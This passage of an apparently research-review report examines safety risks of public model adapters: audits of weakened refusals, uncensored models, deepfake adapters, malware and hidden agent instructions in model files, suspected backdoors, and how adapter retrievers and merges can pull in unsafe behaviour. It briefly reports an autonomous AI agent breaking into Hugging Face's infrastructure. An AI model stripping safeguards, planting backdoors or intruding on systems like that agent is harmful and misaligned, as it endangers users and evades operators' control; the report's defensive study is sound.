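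The faulty adapter was also hard to spot from the model's answers. On ten short prompts, its effect on the model's predictions was within the range of the sound adapters. The researchers caught it only by comparing the names of the base models. They did not measure refusals in any of the merges, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the mislabelled adapter made the model less safe as well as worse at mathematics.

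### Choosing fine-tunes for a safety audit

The most direct evidence on the safety of published fine-tunes comes from *Safety Direction Adapter*, in which Chansu Han and Takeshi Takahashi of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology compared fine-tunes from Hugging Face with the safety-tuned models from the same families. They then tested a patch meant to restore lost refusals.

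They began with text models of one to two billion weights and picked the four with the most fine-tunes. In January 2026 these four had 2,688 derivatives on Hugging Face, counting both adapters and full fine-tunes. A keyword search for terms to do with fine-tuning and safety narrowed the list to 1,298. A language model then read each remaining model card and answered four yes-or-no questions about what it documented:

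| Documented on the card | Cards out of 1,298 |
|---|---|
| The task | 1,067 |
| The training method | 1,060 |
| The training dataset | 362 |
| Safety-related intent or measures | 147 |

These cards were probably better than average, since the keyword search had discarded more than half of the derivatives. Even so, only 28% listed the training data, 11% included anything about safety, and just 65 cards covered all four points. A card also counted as covering safety if it stated that refusals had been removed, so a "yes" on safety was not necessarily reassuring.

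Han and Takahashi then read the best-documented model cards themselves and chose a varied set, deliberately including some models whose makers had removed refusals. They kept 14 checkpoints from two families, Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. These were 11 fine-tunes, the two safety-tuned originals used as baselines, and the pre-trained checkpoint behind the Llama family.

Han and Takahashi acknowledge that an average over these models doesn't estimate the average for Hugging Face, because the models weren't selected at random. The direction of the bias is unclear. Makers who document their work may be more careful than most, which would make the sample safer than Hugging Face as a whole, but the deliberate choice of unsafe models makes it less safe.

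The study lists only one of the 11 fine-tunes, Aegis-SFT-DPO, as an adapter. It lists two others as full fine-tunes, although their training used forms of LoRA.

### How safety changed in the audited models

The audit scored models on four axes, using 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total. Five benchmarks measured compliance with harmful requests, five measured help with cyberattacks, three measured over-refusal and two measured general knowledge and reasoning. Han and Takahashi had used about 60% of the prompts to build their patch, so they scored the models on the rest. Three language models judged each answer, and the majority verdict was used. Each axis score is the unweighted average of its benchmark scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

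The table gives each model's difference from the safety-tuned original in percentage points. A positive number is worse in both columns.

| Model | Purpose | Compliance with harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B family** | | | |
| Pre-trained checkpoint | None | +17.5 | −3.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, with content-safety data | +14.2 | +0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | +5.7 | +1.7 |
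| code-instruct | Programming | +3.1 | −12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | +2.0 | −10.3 |
| Abliterated | Removing refusals | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Step-by-step instructions | −6.2 | +0.5 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B family** | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Programming | +13.5 | +9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Imitating harmful answers | +2.7 | +18.6 |
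| DynaGuard | Checking content against rules | −0.5 | +23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Calling software functions | −18.5 | +29.7 |

The average safety score in the Llama family fell by 4.9 points. This average includes the pre-trained checkpoint, which isn't a fine-tune of the safety-tuned model at all. The eight unrounded differences add up to 39.13 points, of which the checkpoint contributes 17.47. Leaving it out gives

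(39.13 − 17.47) / 7 = 3.1 points

Even 3.1 points probably overstates how much safety training the fine-tuning removed. Han and Takahashi measured how far one layer's weights in each model were from those in the safety-tuned original. The distance was 18.3% for the pre-trained checkpoint, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, but at most 3.8% for the other five models. The most likely explanation is that the makers of Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct started from the pre-trained checkpoint. The other five models lost an average of 0.9 points.

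Whatever its history, Aegis-SFT-DPO is much less safe for a person who downloads it than Meta's own model. Its card even mentions content safety, because its maker trained it on a dataset about that subject. The history suggests that the model never learned to refuse reliably, rather than that it lost its refusals by accident.

The Qwen family's average safety score rose by 0.7 points, but results varied widely between models. Sushi-Coder complied with far more harmful requests than the original. Qwen3-1.7B-FC complied with far fewer, but this is not a clear improvement because it also refused many more harmless requests. Over-refusal in the Qwen family rose by 20.1 points on average. Vikhr-Instruct, from the Llama family, is a better example of a fine-tune that became safer, since it complied with fewer harmful requests and its over-refusal barely changed.

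The other axes also worsened on average. Scores for resisting cyber misuse fell by 4.8 points in the Llama family and 2.3 in the Qwen family. Scores for general knowledge and reasoning fell by more than nine points in both families. Many of these fine-tunes were therefore also worse than the original at ordinary tasks. A downloader might notice this sooner than a change in refusals.

### Results for larger models and adapters

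Han and Takahashi also tested four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B and four of Qwen3.5-27B. These eight are more relevant to adapters because six were LoRAs.

LeetCoder, an adapter that teaches the 8B Llama model to solve programming problems, is the clearest sign of accidental safety weakening in a public adapter. Attaching it raised compliance with harmful requests by 13.3 points and help with cyberattacks by 14.9. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, fell by 9.2 points, so a programmer might well have found the model more agreeable. The weights in the layer that Han and Takahashi examined changed by only 0.2%, which suggests the maker started from the safety-tuned model. LeetCoder's card contains no safety note.

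The other adapters show no consistent pattern. Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-Guard, which is meant to detect unsafe content, reduced compliance with harmful requests by 11.9 points and raised over-refusal by 9.2. One adapter for the 27B Qwen model was designed to remove refusals and increased compliance with harmful requests by 6.4 points. Another, which its maker described as a jailbreak, increased it by only 0.3. Across all eight derivatives, the average safety score rose by 1.4 points in the Llama group and fell by 2.3 in the Qwen group.

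### How reliable the audit's scores are

Some results for uncensored models are surprising enough to cast doubt on the scoring. Removing a model's refusals should make it score much worse on safety, but Abliterated's rate of compliance with harmful requests was only 1.9 points higher than the original model's. An "Uncensored" adapter for the 8B Llama model had a compliance rate 3.8 points lower than the original's, although it gave more help with cyberattacks. The makers' methods may not have worked well. The original Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct also had a safety score of only 55.8, so it had fewer refusals to remove than one might expect.

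Disagreement among the judges is another possible reason. In an analysis of 275,966 answers, all three judges gave the same label only 22.4% of the time. Pairs of judges agreed on 36.2% to 53.5% of answers. The judges' instructions offered two labels, so two judges choosing at random would agree about half the time. These figures come from the answers of models with the patch attached, but the same judges also scored the models without it. Han and Takahashi treat the sizes of the changes as only a rough indication.

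Every model received the same opening instructions, which told it to refuse unsafe requests. This makes the comparison fairer, but anyone who runs these models without such instructions might see more harmful answers.

Differences of two or three points, including the average losses, are therefore weak evidence. Changes of 13 points or more, such as those for LeetCoder and Sushi-Coder, are more credible, although someone should repeat the measurements with better judges. The audit gives good reason to test each fine-tune individually, but it does not support a general rule that published fine-tunes are less safe than their originals.

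### Openly uncensored models

Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article on the news site Transformer. That was about 0.2% of the 2.9 million models on the site that month. Heretic is a tool that removes safety training.

The article does not identify who made this count, which covers models of every kind, not just adapters. A count of tags misses uncensored models whose publishers used other words, and it can include several copies of the same model in different file formats. It also relies on publishers' own labels, and the audit's results for Abliterated suggest that a model with such a tag may refuse almost as often as the original.

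In other cases, removing a model's safety restrictions works well. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tested the recent downloadable model GLM-5.3 in September 2026. With its restrictions removed, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. The publisher of another modified version claims that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

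Hugging Face removes some of these models. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its publisher had marketed for offensive cyber operations. Other models from the same publisher stayed online, and the company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. The July count may therefore be out of date, though removing individual models would hardly change a total of 6,500.

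### Deepfake adapters

Many image adapters teach a model to draw a particular person, so the harm falls on that person and doesn't depend on whether a chatbot refuses a request. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* classified about 15% of Civitai's adapters as deepfake adapters, meaning ones designed to imitate specific individuals. If that share applies to all the adapters counted up to January 2025, about 33,000 were deepfake adapters. This figure includes every adapter that imitates a person, whether or not people use it to make sexual images.

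Models meant for sexual deepfakes are harder to count because Civitai forbids sexually explicit images of identifiable people, which gives publishers a reason not to advertise that use. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) collected models tagged "Celebrity" and looked for warning signs in their descriptions and other details. This method can find tagged models of famous people, but it will miss many models of private individuals.

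Demand is easier to observe because Civitai lets users post bounties, which are requests for someone else to make a model or image. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that most bounties ask for LoRAs, and that some ask for adult material or deepfakes. A LoRA is more useful to the requester than a single image because they can reuse it and share it.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) collected 4,216 working links to models shared on the forum 4chan. Publishers had described 1,451 of these models as sexually explicit. Among the explicit LoRAs that imitated a specific person, 98.6% targeted female celebrities. That percentage comes from a community that exchanges such material, so it can't be applied to image adapters in general.

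The same study found that deleting a model from a hub often leaves it available elsewhere. One public archive hosted 98.7% of the explicit models. Nearly all of the models shared there had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, and their original platform had deleted 63.0% of them at least once. A survey of a hub's current contents would miss deleted models, although anyone with the link can still download them.

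### Deepfake apps on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI Forensics published findings on Hugging Face Spaces rather than adapters. Spaces are small hosted apps that let people run a model in a web browser without installing anything. Bouchaud and Semenzin examined them in three ways.

Researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task, then used a language model to review the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked the output, and none checked what the user submitted. The researchers also tested nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces, and seven complied when prompted to undress a person in an AI-generated picture.

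Finally, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces of their own, which recorded users' requests and returned an error message instead of an image. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. They estimate that 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. They used a language model to classify the requests and checked only some of its decisions by hand.

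Bouchaud and Semenzin's figures show that ordinary users were trying to make these images and that most of the leading models would have produced them. But the researchers deliberately chose popular Spaces and image editing, where misuse is most likely, so the figures don't represent a typical Space or model. The figures also don't show how many of the tested models relied on adapters.

### Malware in model files

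A model download can include harmful software even if the model has learned nothing harmful. Düzgün's scan of 3.27 million repositories, published on the security site Malspark in November 2026, found five malicious models from two publishers, with 2,428 downloads in total. The number of victims may be lower, since Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and someone who downloads a file may never run it.

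All five models used GGUF, a popular file format for running language models on personal computers. One publisher had uploaded two uncensored models whose files contained a hidden program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The other publisher's models had hidden instructions for AI agents in the chat template, the code that formats a conversation before the model reads it.

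The model's weights were not the problem in either case. Düzgün offers a tool that removes the harmful parts and leaves the weights unchanged. The scan can't rule out backdoors learned through training, because those exist only in the weights. Five repositories out of 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but that is the rate of these particular kinds of malware, not of malicious adapters.

A publisher can also disclose one danger while hiding another. People who downloaded those two models knew the models were uncensored but did not know about the remote-control program. The publisher changed the chat templates some days after the original upload, so a repository that is harmless when first checked may not stay harmless.

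### The search for backdoored adapters in real use

None of these surveys documents a language-model adapter with a learned backdoor harming anyone outside an experiment. This is only weak evidence that such adapters are rare, because the surveys were not designed to find them. Aharon and colleagues checked names and sizes, and Han and Takahashi used standard test prompts, which would trigger a backdoor only by chance.

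The study that came closest to a search for backdoors covered image adapters. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), which is about detecting adapters that generate child sexual abuse material, draws on the public descriptions and training records of 63,288 image LoRAs from a large hosting platform. Only 13,224 had detailed training records from one widely used program. Of these, 22, or about 0.2%, had all the features that the researchers associated with a backdoor.

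These 22 adapters are only suspected of containing backdoors. Image adapters often have a harmless trigger word that makes the advertised character or style appear, so their training can resemble backdoor training. The true number could also be higher, because more than three-quarters of the adapters had no detailed training records, and a publisher with something to hide could leave those records out.

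An intruder could in principle add a backdoor to a popular model by altering it on the hub itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure in July. The intruder gained access to some internal datasets and service credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

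## How retrieval systems choose and combine adapters

A retriever chooses adapters anew for each request, so an adapter's effect on users depends on the criteria the retriever uses to score it. The published designs score adapters on relevance to the request or accuracy at a task, but none checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

### How LoraRetriever works

LoraRetriever, which Zhao and colleagues built for changing pools of adapters, uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts on similar subjects have similar embeddings.

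The system first gives each adapter an embedding of its own. It takes about a dozen random examples from the adapter's training data, puts the same short instruction in front of each one, and averages the results:

E(φ) = (1/m) Σ E(I ⊕ xᵢ)

Here φ is the adapter, m is the number of examples, xᵢ is the i-th example, I is the instruction, and ⊕ means joining two pieces of text. The instruction is "Represent the sentence for similar task retrieval", which makes the embedding depend more on the kind of task and less on incidental wording.

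When a request x arrives, the system embeds it in the same way and compares it with every adapter:

s(x, φ) = cos(E(I ⊕ x), E(φ))

The cosine between two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The system ranks the adapters by this score and keeps the top k, for example the top three.

Zhao and colleagues trained the embedding model to place examples of the same task close together and examples of different tasks far apart. They trained it on only 40% of their tasks, to imitate a pool that later receives new adapters. In a pool of 48 adapters, each made for one task, the right adapter ranked first for 63.2% of requests and in the top three for 89.1%. So even in this small, orderly pool, an adapter for another task ranked first for more than a third of requests.

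LoraRetriever can use the adapters it retrieves in three ways: selection uses only the best match, mixture averages the adapters' outputs, and fusion averages their weights. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, using a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, selection scored 70.0, mixture 67.9 and fusion 51.4. Without access to the adapter made for the task, mixture scored higher than selection, 64.3 to 60.6. This gives operators a good reason to combine several adapters when their pool lacks an exact match.

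A high score for a medical question means that the adapter's training examples look medical. The ranking does not use the adapter's weights, so if a publisher uploads a new version that refuses less, the score stays the same unless someone also replaces the examples.

A longer follow-up, *Retrieval-Augmented Mixture of LoRA Experts for Uploadable Machine Learning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024), describes a service in which contributors train adapters on their own data and upload them to a central platform, which then selects adapters for each user's request. The extended system, called RAMoLE, adds a small trained component that sets the weight of each retrieved adapter, including adapters uploaded after the component was trained. This is convenient for contributors, but it also lets a new adapter influence answers as soon as it enters the pool, so any protection would have to come from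 the platform's rules for admitting adapters.

### Other ways to score an adapter

Publishers often withhold their training data, so some systems use other evidence of what an adapter does. *Stylus* (Luo, Wong et al., 2024) matches image requests with written descriptions of about 75,000 image adapters from Civitai and Hugging Face. Because many publishers' descriptions were wrong, misleading or missing, a model that can read both images and text writes a new description from each adapter's sample pictures and model card. Stylus then shortlists 150 adapters by cosine similarity, and a language model splits the request into parts, such as "dogs" and "snow", and assigns suitable adapters to each.

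Stylus's only safety measure came before scoring, when Luo and colleagues excluded adapters that Civitai had labelled as not safe for work. This filter depends on the accuracy of the labels, and it doesn't exclude adapters that imitate real people but aren't labelled sexual. About 70% of the remaining adapters depicted characters or celebrities, mostly from anime and games, and one of the paper's examples is an adapter for the actor Dwayne Johnson.

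Stylus also shows that choosing adapters by relevance alone can give worse results than using none. Luo and colleagues merged the three adapters whose descriptions were most similar to the prompt, skipping the language model's check, and measured how well the pictures matched the prompts. The score was 24.93, compared with 27.22 for the unmodified image model, 26.34 for three random adapters, and 27.25 with the check in place. The random adapters mostly altered things the prompt hadn't mentioned, while the relevant ones altered its subject, for example by turning ordinary elephants into film characters.

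*LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) describes a method that scores adapters using their weights, without needing examples or descriptions. As a model processes text, it represents each token at each layer as a vector x. An adapter responds strongly to some directions of x and weakly to others. LAG first compares x with each adapter's strongest direction and keeps the 20 best matches. It then measures how much of x lies along all the directions each of the 20 responds to, and applies the adapter with the highest score to that token at that layer.

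The researchers tested LAG with 1,000 adapters, each trained on one Wikipedia article, plus a few task-specific adapters. It reached 92.1% of the performance of a system given the adapters to use, while the model with no adapters reached 59.5%. They had trained the article adapters on a pre-trained checkpoint and then attached them to the instruction-tuned model, deliberately creating the kind of base-model mismatch that is common on public hubs. This worked well on factual tasks, but those tasks don't measure its effect on refusals. Testers would also find it hard to decide which adapters to examine, because a single reply can use a different one for every token and layer.

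D Souza, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAWeaver*, look at the direction in which an adapter pushes the model. For each layer they calculate two vectors:

p = BAμ and r = BAh

BA is the adapter's weight change, μ is the model's average internal state on examples from the adapter's training data, and h is its average state on the new request. The score is the cosine between r and p, which is high when the adapter pushes the request in the same direction as its own training examples. In tests that withheld the adapter made for each task, this method averaged 47.7 against LoraRetriever's 46.0 on the smaller of two Llama 2 models, and 54.5 against 47.0 on the larger.

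The only aspect of the adapter's behaviour that affects this score is how consistent its responses are with its past ones. An adapter that weakens refusals in the same way on every input is as consistent as a sound adapter.

LoRAuter, described in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026), is the system closest to retrieval from a real hub. It keeps a list of tasks, each with up to 200 test questions, and runs the adapters on those questions to find the best one for each task. It then matches each new request to the most similar tasks and combines the adapters that did best on them. Operators can change the measure used for any task, so a refusal test would be easier to add to this design than to the others. The published experiments measured only task performance.

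Dhasade and colleagues ran LoRAuter on 1,567 adapters for Llama 2 7B that the public had uploaded to Hugging Face. The model they link to is the pre-trained checkpoint, so any reliable refusals would have to come from the adapters. They warn that their method inherits harmful behaviour from the models and adapters it uses, and they recommend careful vetting and safety filters.

The table compares the five designs.

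| System | What it scores | How often it chooses | Where safety enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoraRetriever | Similarity between the request and training examples | Once per request | Nowhere |
| Stylus | Similarity between the request and a rewritten description | Once per request, for each part of it | A label filter before scoring |
| LAG | Strength of the match between a token and the adapter's weights | Every token and layer | Nowhere |
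| LoRAWeaver | Direction of the adapter's response | Once per request, for each layer | Nowhere |
| LoRAuter | Similarity to known tasks, then accuracy on them | Once per request | Nowhere |

### How much weight an unsafe adapter receives

Suppose a user asks a medical question and the retriever finds two relevant adapters. The safe one scores 0.82. The other scores 0.80 and has lost most of its refusals. LoRAWeaver turns such scores into shares of the mix with a formula called a softmax:

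λᵢ = exp(τsᵢ) / Σ exp(τsⱼ)

Here sᵢ is an adapter's score and λᵢ is its share. The constant τ, the inverse temperature, controls how strongly the formula favours the higher score. With τ = 10, the safe adapter's share is

exp(8.2) / (exp(8.2) + exp(8.0)) = 3,641 / (3,641 + 2,981) ≈ 0.55

The unsafe adapter gets the remaining 0.45 of the mix. LoraRetriever's mixture would give each adapter half, because it uses the scores only to select adapters, not to weight them. Reducing the unsafe adapter's share to a tenth would require either raising the inverse temperature τ to about 110 or, at τ = 10, lowering that adapter's score to about 0.60.

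Using only the top match would exclude the unsafe adapter in this case. But the two scores differ by only 0.02, and choosing different examples to represent each adapter could easily reverse their order, making the unsafe adapter the only one used.

An unsafe adapter with a 45% share of the mix may have much more or less than 45% of its full effect on refusals. A reply's opening words largely determine whether the model refuses, so a small change in the mix could change the outcome for many requests or for hardly any. Adapters also differ greatly in size. If the unsafe adapter were as large as the largest sound one that Aharon and colleagues merged (16.62) and the safe one as small as the smallest (1.07), their contributions at shares of 45% and 55% would be about 7.5 and 0.6. LoRAWeaver's score wouldn't reveal this imbalance because a cosine ignores size, but the adapters' full sizes still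 count when the system combines them.

### The chance of retrieving an unsafe adapter

A second calculation concerns how often an unsafe adapter is chosen at all. Suppose 5% of a pool is unsafe and the retriever draws three adapters independently. The chance that all three are safe is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, so the chance of at least one unsafe adapter is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

The figure is 23% with five adapters and 79% with 30, the number in many of Liu and colleagues' merges. The 5% is only an illustration.

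A retrieval system chooses all three adapters for the same request, so the choices aren't independent. Adapters on one subject resemble each other, and some may share a flaw because their makers used the same dataset. If each choice still had a 5% chance of being unsafe on average, the chance of at least one unsafe adapter would range from 5%, if unsafe adapters always appeared together, to 15%, if they never did. Dependence alone can therefore lower the chance well below the 14% for independent choices, but can raise it by only about one percentage point.

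That average can hide a serious problem for some users. If 40% of medical adapters were unsafe and nearly all adapters for other subjects were safe, three independent draws would include at least one unsafe adapter for 78% of medical questions but for almost no other questions.

A retriever may also choose unsafe adapters at a higher or lower rate than their share of the pool. An uncensored role-playing adapter would rarely match a question about tax, which lowers the risk for ordinary users. Unsafe adapters on popular subjects, or with many near-copies in the pool, would be chosen more often.

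A system like LoraRetriever could be most likely to attach an uncensored adapter when a request is harmful, which is when refusal matters most. If the adapter's training examples consist of harmful questions and compliant answers, a harmful request will probably resemble them more than it resembles any other adapter's examples.

### How useful public adapters are

These risks would be easier to accept if public adapters made models much better. Liu and colleagues tested whether they do, using 958 public LoRAs for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and 62 tasks, including school mathematics, science exams and sorting tweets by topic. They gave each method 100 labelled examples per task. Most of the methods chose one fixed combination of adapters for each task, unlike the retrievers above.

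The researchers also trained a new adapter for each task on the same 100 examples. Earlier studies often left out this comparison, although anyone with enough labelled data to tune a merge could make it. The table gives average accuracy across the 62 tasks.

| Method | Public adapters only | With the new adapter added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 30 random adapters | 49.6% | 53.6% |
| LoraHub | 56.3% | 66.3% |
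| AdaMerging | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| π-Tuning | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Liu and colleagues' own method | 65.2% | 67.5% |

The model scored 46.7% with no adapter and 65.7% with the new adapter alone. Merging public adapters improved the original model considerably, but the best result was only 1.8 points better than training a new adapter. π-Tuning's 66.8% comes only partly from reuse, because that method trains a new adapter while it merges the others.

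Liu and colleagues then replaced the public adapters' weights with random numbers of a similar spread, leaving the new adapter unchanged. Accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 67.5% with the real weights, so what the public adapters had learned contributed almost nothing once the new adapter was included.

The researchers think the extra material acts as regularisation, stopping the new adapter from fitting its 100 examples too closely. This explanation is incomplete, because the standard regularisation methods they tried reached at most 65.9%. The result also applies only when the mix includes the new adapter. In mixes without it, adapters chosen for their accuracy on the task did better than randomly chosen ones, so some public adapters contain useful knowledge.

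The main finding held for a second model, Qwen3-4B, with 1,956 public adapters. The new adapter scored 66.8% and the best merge 68.1%. With only ten labelled examples per task, public adapters were more helpful than random numbers, and LoraHub with the new adapter reached 58.7%, against 54.6% for the new adapter alone. But the paper lists the unmodified model's score in that test as 57.8%, so the gain over using no adapter at all may be less than one point. (That score matches Qwen's in the other tests and not Llama's, which leaves some doubt about the comparison.)

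Reuse worked better when Liu and colleagues replaced the public pool with the adapters they had trained for the other tasks. Merging then gave consistent gains over random weights, but the advantage almost disappeared when they removed the 20 most helpful adapters for each task. An adapter seems to help only if its task is closely related to the new one, and a pool of nearly 1,000 public adapters often contained no such adapter. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?*, reached a similar conclusion from controlled reasoning tasks. Reuse often failed to combine facts from unrelated training sets but could succeed when the sets shared a solution pattern.

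This helps explain why studies of purpose-built pools found larger gains. LoraRetriever, LoRAWeaver and LoRAuter all used a pool of 48 adapters of the same rank, one for each test task, while the ranks of Liu and colleagues' public adapters ranged from 4 to 512. LoRAuter reached 101.2% of the score of the adapter made for each task when the pool included that adapter, and 88.4% when it didn't. With the 1,567 public adapters, it reached 85.7% without test questions for the task and 89.6% with them, so training an adapter for the task again beat retrieving one from a hub.

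Some reported gains also depend on a weak comparison. *Task-Aware LoRA Adapter Composition via Similarity Retrieval in Vector Databases* reports that adapters merged from a pool of 22 scored 70.95% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and 77.62% on RTE, a test of logical inference. The adapters trained for those two tasks scored 46% and 52%, which is no better than guessing because both tests offer two possible answers. Beating them is therefore weak evidence that retrieval helps.

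Liu and colleagues' results considerably weaken the case for automatic reuse when a user has a narrow task and 100 labelled examples. Training a new adapter gives nearly all the benefit without exposing the user to strangers' files. If extra material helps mainly as regularisation, random numbers can serve the same purpose, and they can't contain a planted backdoor. The new adapter could still accidentally weaken the model's refusals, and Liu and colleagues did not measure whether the random numbers also did.

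Retrieval may still be worthwhile for a general assistant that receives every kind of request, if the pool covers those requests well. The assistant's operator can't collect 100 examples and train an adapter each time.

### Why merging can change safety

In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues reported in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that several popular merging methods passed on unsafe behaviour along with expertise. Their study merged whole models, not adapters. Including safety examples in the data used to tune the merge reduced the problem. The adapter-merging methods that Liu and colleagues compared do not use safety examples.

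Dilution is one way in which a merge can lose refusals. Suppose an operator starts from a pre-trained checkpoint and combines one adapter that teaches refusals with two subject adapters that don't. An equal average leaves the refusal adapter at a third of its strength. (Merging can also work in the other direction, and a repair method called SafeMERGE uses it to restore refusals.)

Some merging methods also create changes that none of the original adapters contained. If software averages the B matrices and the A matrices of two adapters separately, the merged change is

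½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The first two products come from the original adapters, each at a quarter of its strength. The last two combine half of one adapter with half of the other, and nobody trained or tested these combinations. With three adapters, six of the nine products are mixed. *LORASPACE* (Sathiyalogeswaran, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) points out that LoraRetriever's fusion creates these extra terms, which may partly explain its low scores.

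Averaging the adapters' outputs avoids the mixed products, but it doesn't isolate one adapter from another. As D Souza and colleagues note, mixing the outputs at a layer is mathematically the same as adding the weighted changes together:

λ₁B₁A₁x + λ₂B₂A₂x = (λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂)x

A system that keeps adapter files separate is as exposed to an unsafe adapter as one that correctly merges them in the same proportions. Image systems sometimes run the whole model once per adapter to reduce interference, but six adapters then require six runs, which gives operators a strong reason to merge.

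Some rules meant to select relevant adapters in practice favour those with large weight changes, which can be especially disruptive. When Liu and colleagues used π-Tuning with Qwen, its similarity measure chose adapters whose weight changes were on average more than twice as large as those chosen by other methods. Accuracy fell from 57.8% with no adapters to 25.3%. The researchers suspect that the large changes interfered with each other. They measured accuracy but not refusals.

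A newer experiment looked at whether merging can bring back behaviour that training had suppressed. Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, trained two adapters for Qwen3-14B, one on medical text and one on instructions and answers. The merged model was

W' = W + αΔ₁ + (1 − α)Δ₂

where Δ₁ is the medical adapter's change and Δ₂ the instruction adapter's. As α rose, the model increasingly wrote out its reasoning even when the prompt forbade it.

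This is only indirect evidence about safety, because the experiment measured written-out reasoning, not refusals. Raising α also reduces the instruction adapter's share, so dilution could account for some of the effect. Zou's headline figure, a 3- to 15-fold increase, compares the medical adapter alone with the instruction adapter alone, not mixtures of the two. The experiment makes it plausible that merging could restore suppressed compliance with harmful requests, but someone would have to test refusals directly to find out.

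Adapters that each pass a safety check alone can be unsafe together. Checking every combination is impractical, because a pool of 1,000 adapters contains

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs

Testing every pair among 1,000 adapters would take 347 days on one machine, at one minute per pair. Testing all of the roughly 166 million groups of three at the same rate would take 316 years. Each group would be tested with only one set of mixing shares, but a softmax produces different shares for every request.

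### Loading adapters on request

A retriever only selects adapters, and other software loads them. Some serving systems are designed to keep thousands of adapters ready for one base model. Zhao and colleagues mention S-LoRA as an example, in which the user specifies one adapter per request.

Other tools can fetch an adapter from a hub while the model is running. LoRAX, an open-source server from Predibase, accepts the name of a Hugging Face adapter in a request, downloads the adapter if necessary and can merge several for the same request. The widely used server vLLM can also load adapters while running, but operators must switch this on, and its documentation warns of the security risk.

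These tools don't decide which adapters are relevant. But if an operator connects one to a retriever that searches a hub, an adapter uploaded by a stranger could affect a user's answer without anyone at the operator having seen it. If the system fetches the latest version each time, an earlier check also wouldn't cover any changes the publisher had made since. An operator can avoid both problems by allowing only a fixed list of adapters and versions, but would then give up the constantly growing pool of adapters that systems such as RAMoLE were designed for.

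The experiments on these retrievers did not measure how often the retrievers choose unsafe adapters from a public pool. The risk is inferred from the retrievers' design and has not been observed in use. Liu and colleagues' collection would be well suited to measuring it, because its adapters were made for a safety-tuned model. Researchers could send a retriever harmful and harmless requests, record which adapters it chose, and compare the answers with those of the same model without an adapter.

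## How well adapters can be screened before use

An operator could screen each adapter before admitting it to a pool, and a person could do the same before downloading one. A malware scan searches the file for harmful code. A behavioural test checks the base model's answers with the adapter attached. Weight inspection looks for suspicious patterns in the adapter's weights without running the model. The table shows what each check can catch.

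| Check | Refusals weakened by accident | Refusals removed openly | Hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware scan | No | No | No |
| Behavioural test | Yes, if the change is large | Yes | Sometimes |
| Weight inspection | Untested | Possibly | Yes in some laboratory tests, no in others |

### What hubs scan for

Hugging Face runs the antivirus program ClamAV on every file each time a publisher changes a repository, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Cisco provides an updated version of ClamAV for these scans. If a scan finds an unsafe file, visitors to the repository's page see a warning.

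Files in the older pickle format need a separate check, because loading one can run code on the user's computer. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes a scanner that reads the file without running it, lists the functions it would call and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face warns that this is "not 100% foolproof". It also displays results from outside scanners, including JFrog, Protect AI and, since 2025, VirusTotal (VirusTotal, 2025).

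These scanners produce both false positives and false negatives. According to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, Hugging Face marks some harmless models as dangerous and leaves some malicious ones unmarked. The five malicious models that Düzgün found in November 2026 were all publicly available.

Even a perfect malware scanner would not detect an adapter that weakens refusals, because malware scanners don't test how an adapter's weights affect a model's answers.

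People can easily mistake a clean scan for a broader safety check. Hyperstack, a cloud company, used to let customers import adapters from Hugging Face. According to Hyperstack's *Importing Models*, an adapter had to meet some format requirements and pass Hugging Face's scans, but Hyperstack ran no security checks of its own. An adapter that made a model comply with every harmful request could have met those conditions.

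Image hubs scan files too. Civitai's *ModelClamScan* reference page describes an operation that runs the ClamAV antivirus scanner on a model file. A smaller hub, Arc en Ciel, normally offers a file for download only after a clean scan, and it blocks pickle formats. These measures protect the downloader's computer, but they don't show what images an adapter can produce.

### Testing an adapter's answers

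Comparing the base model's answers with and without an adapter can reveal weakened refusals, whether or not the adapter's maker intended them. Han and Takahashi found weakened refusals this way when they audited the programming adapter LeetCoder.

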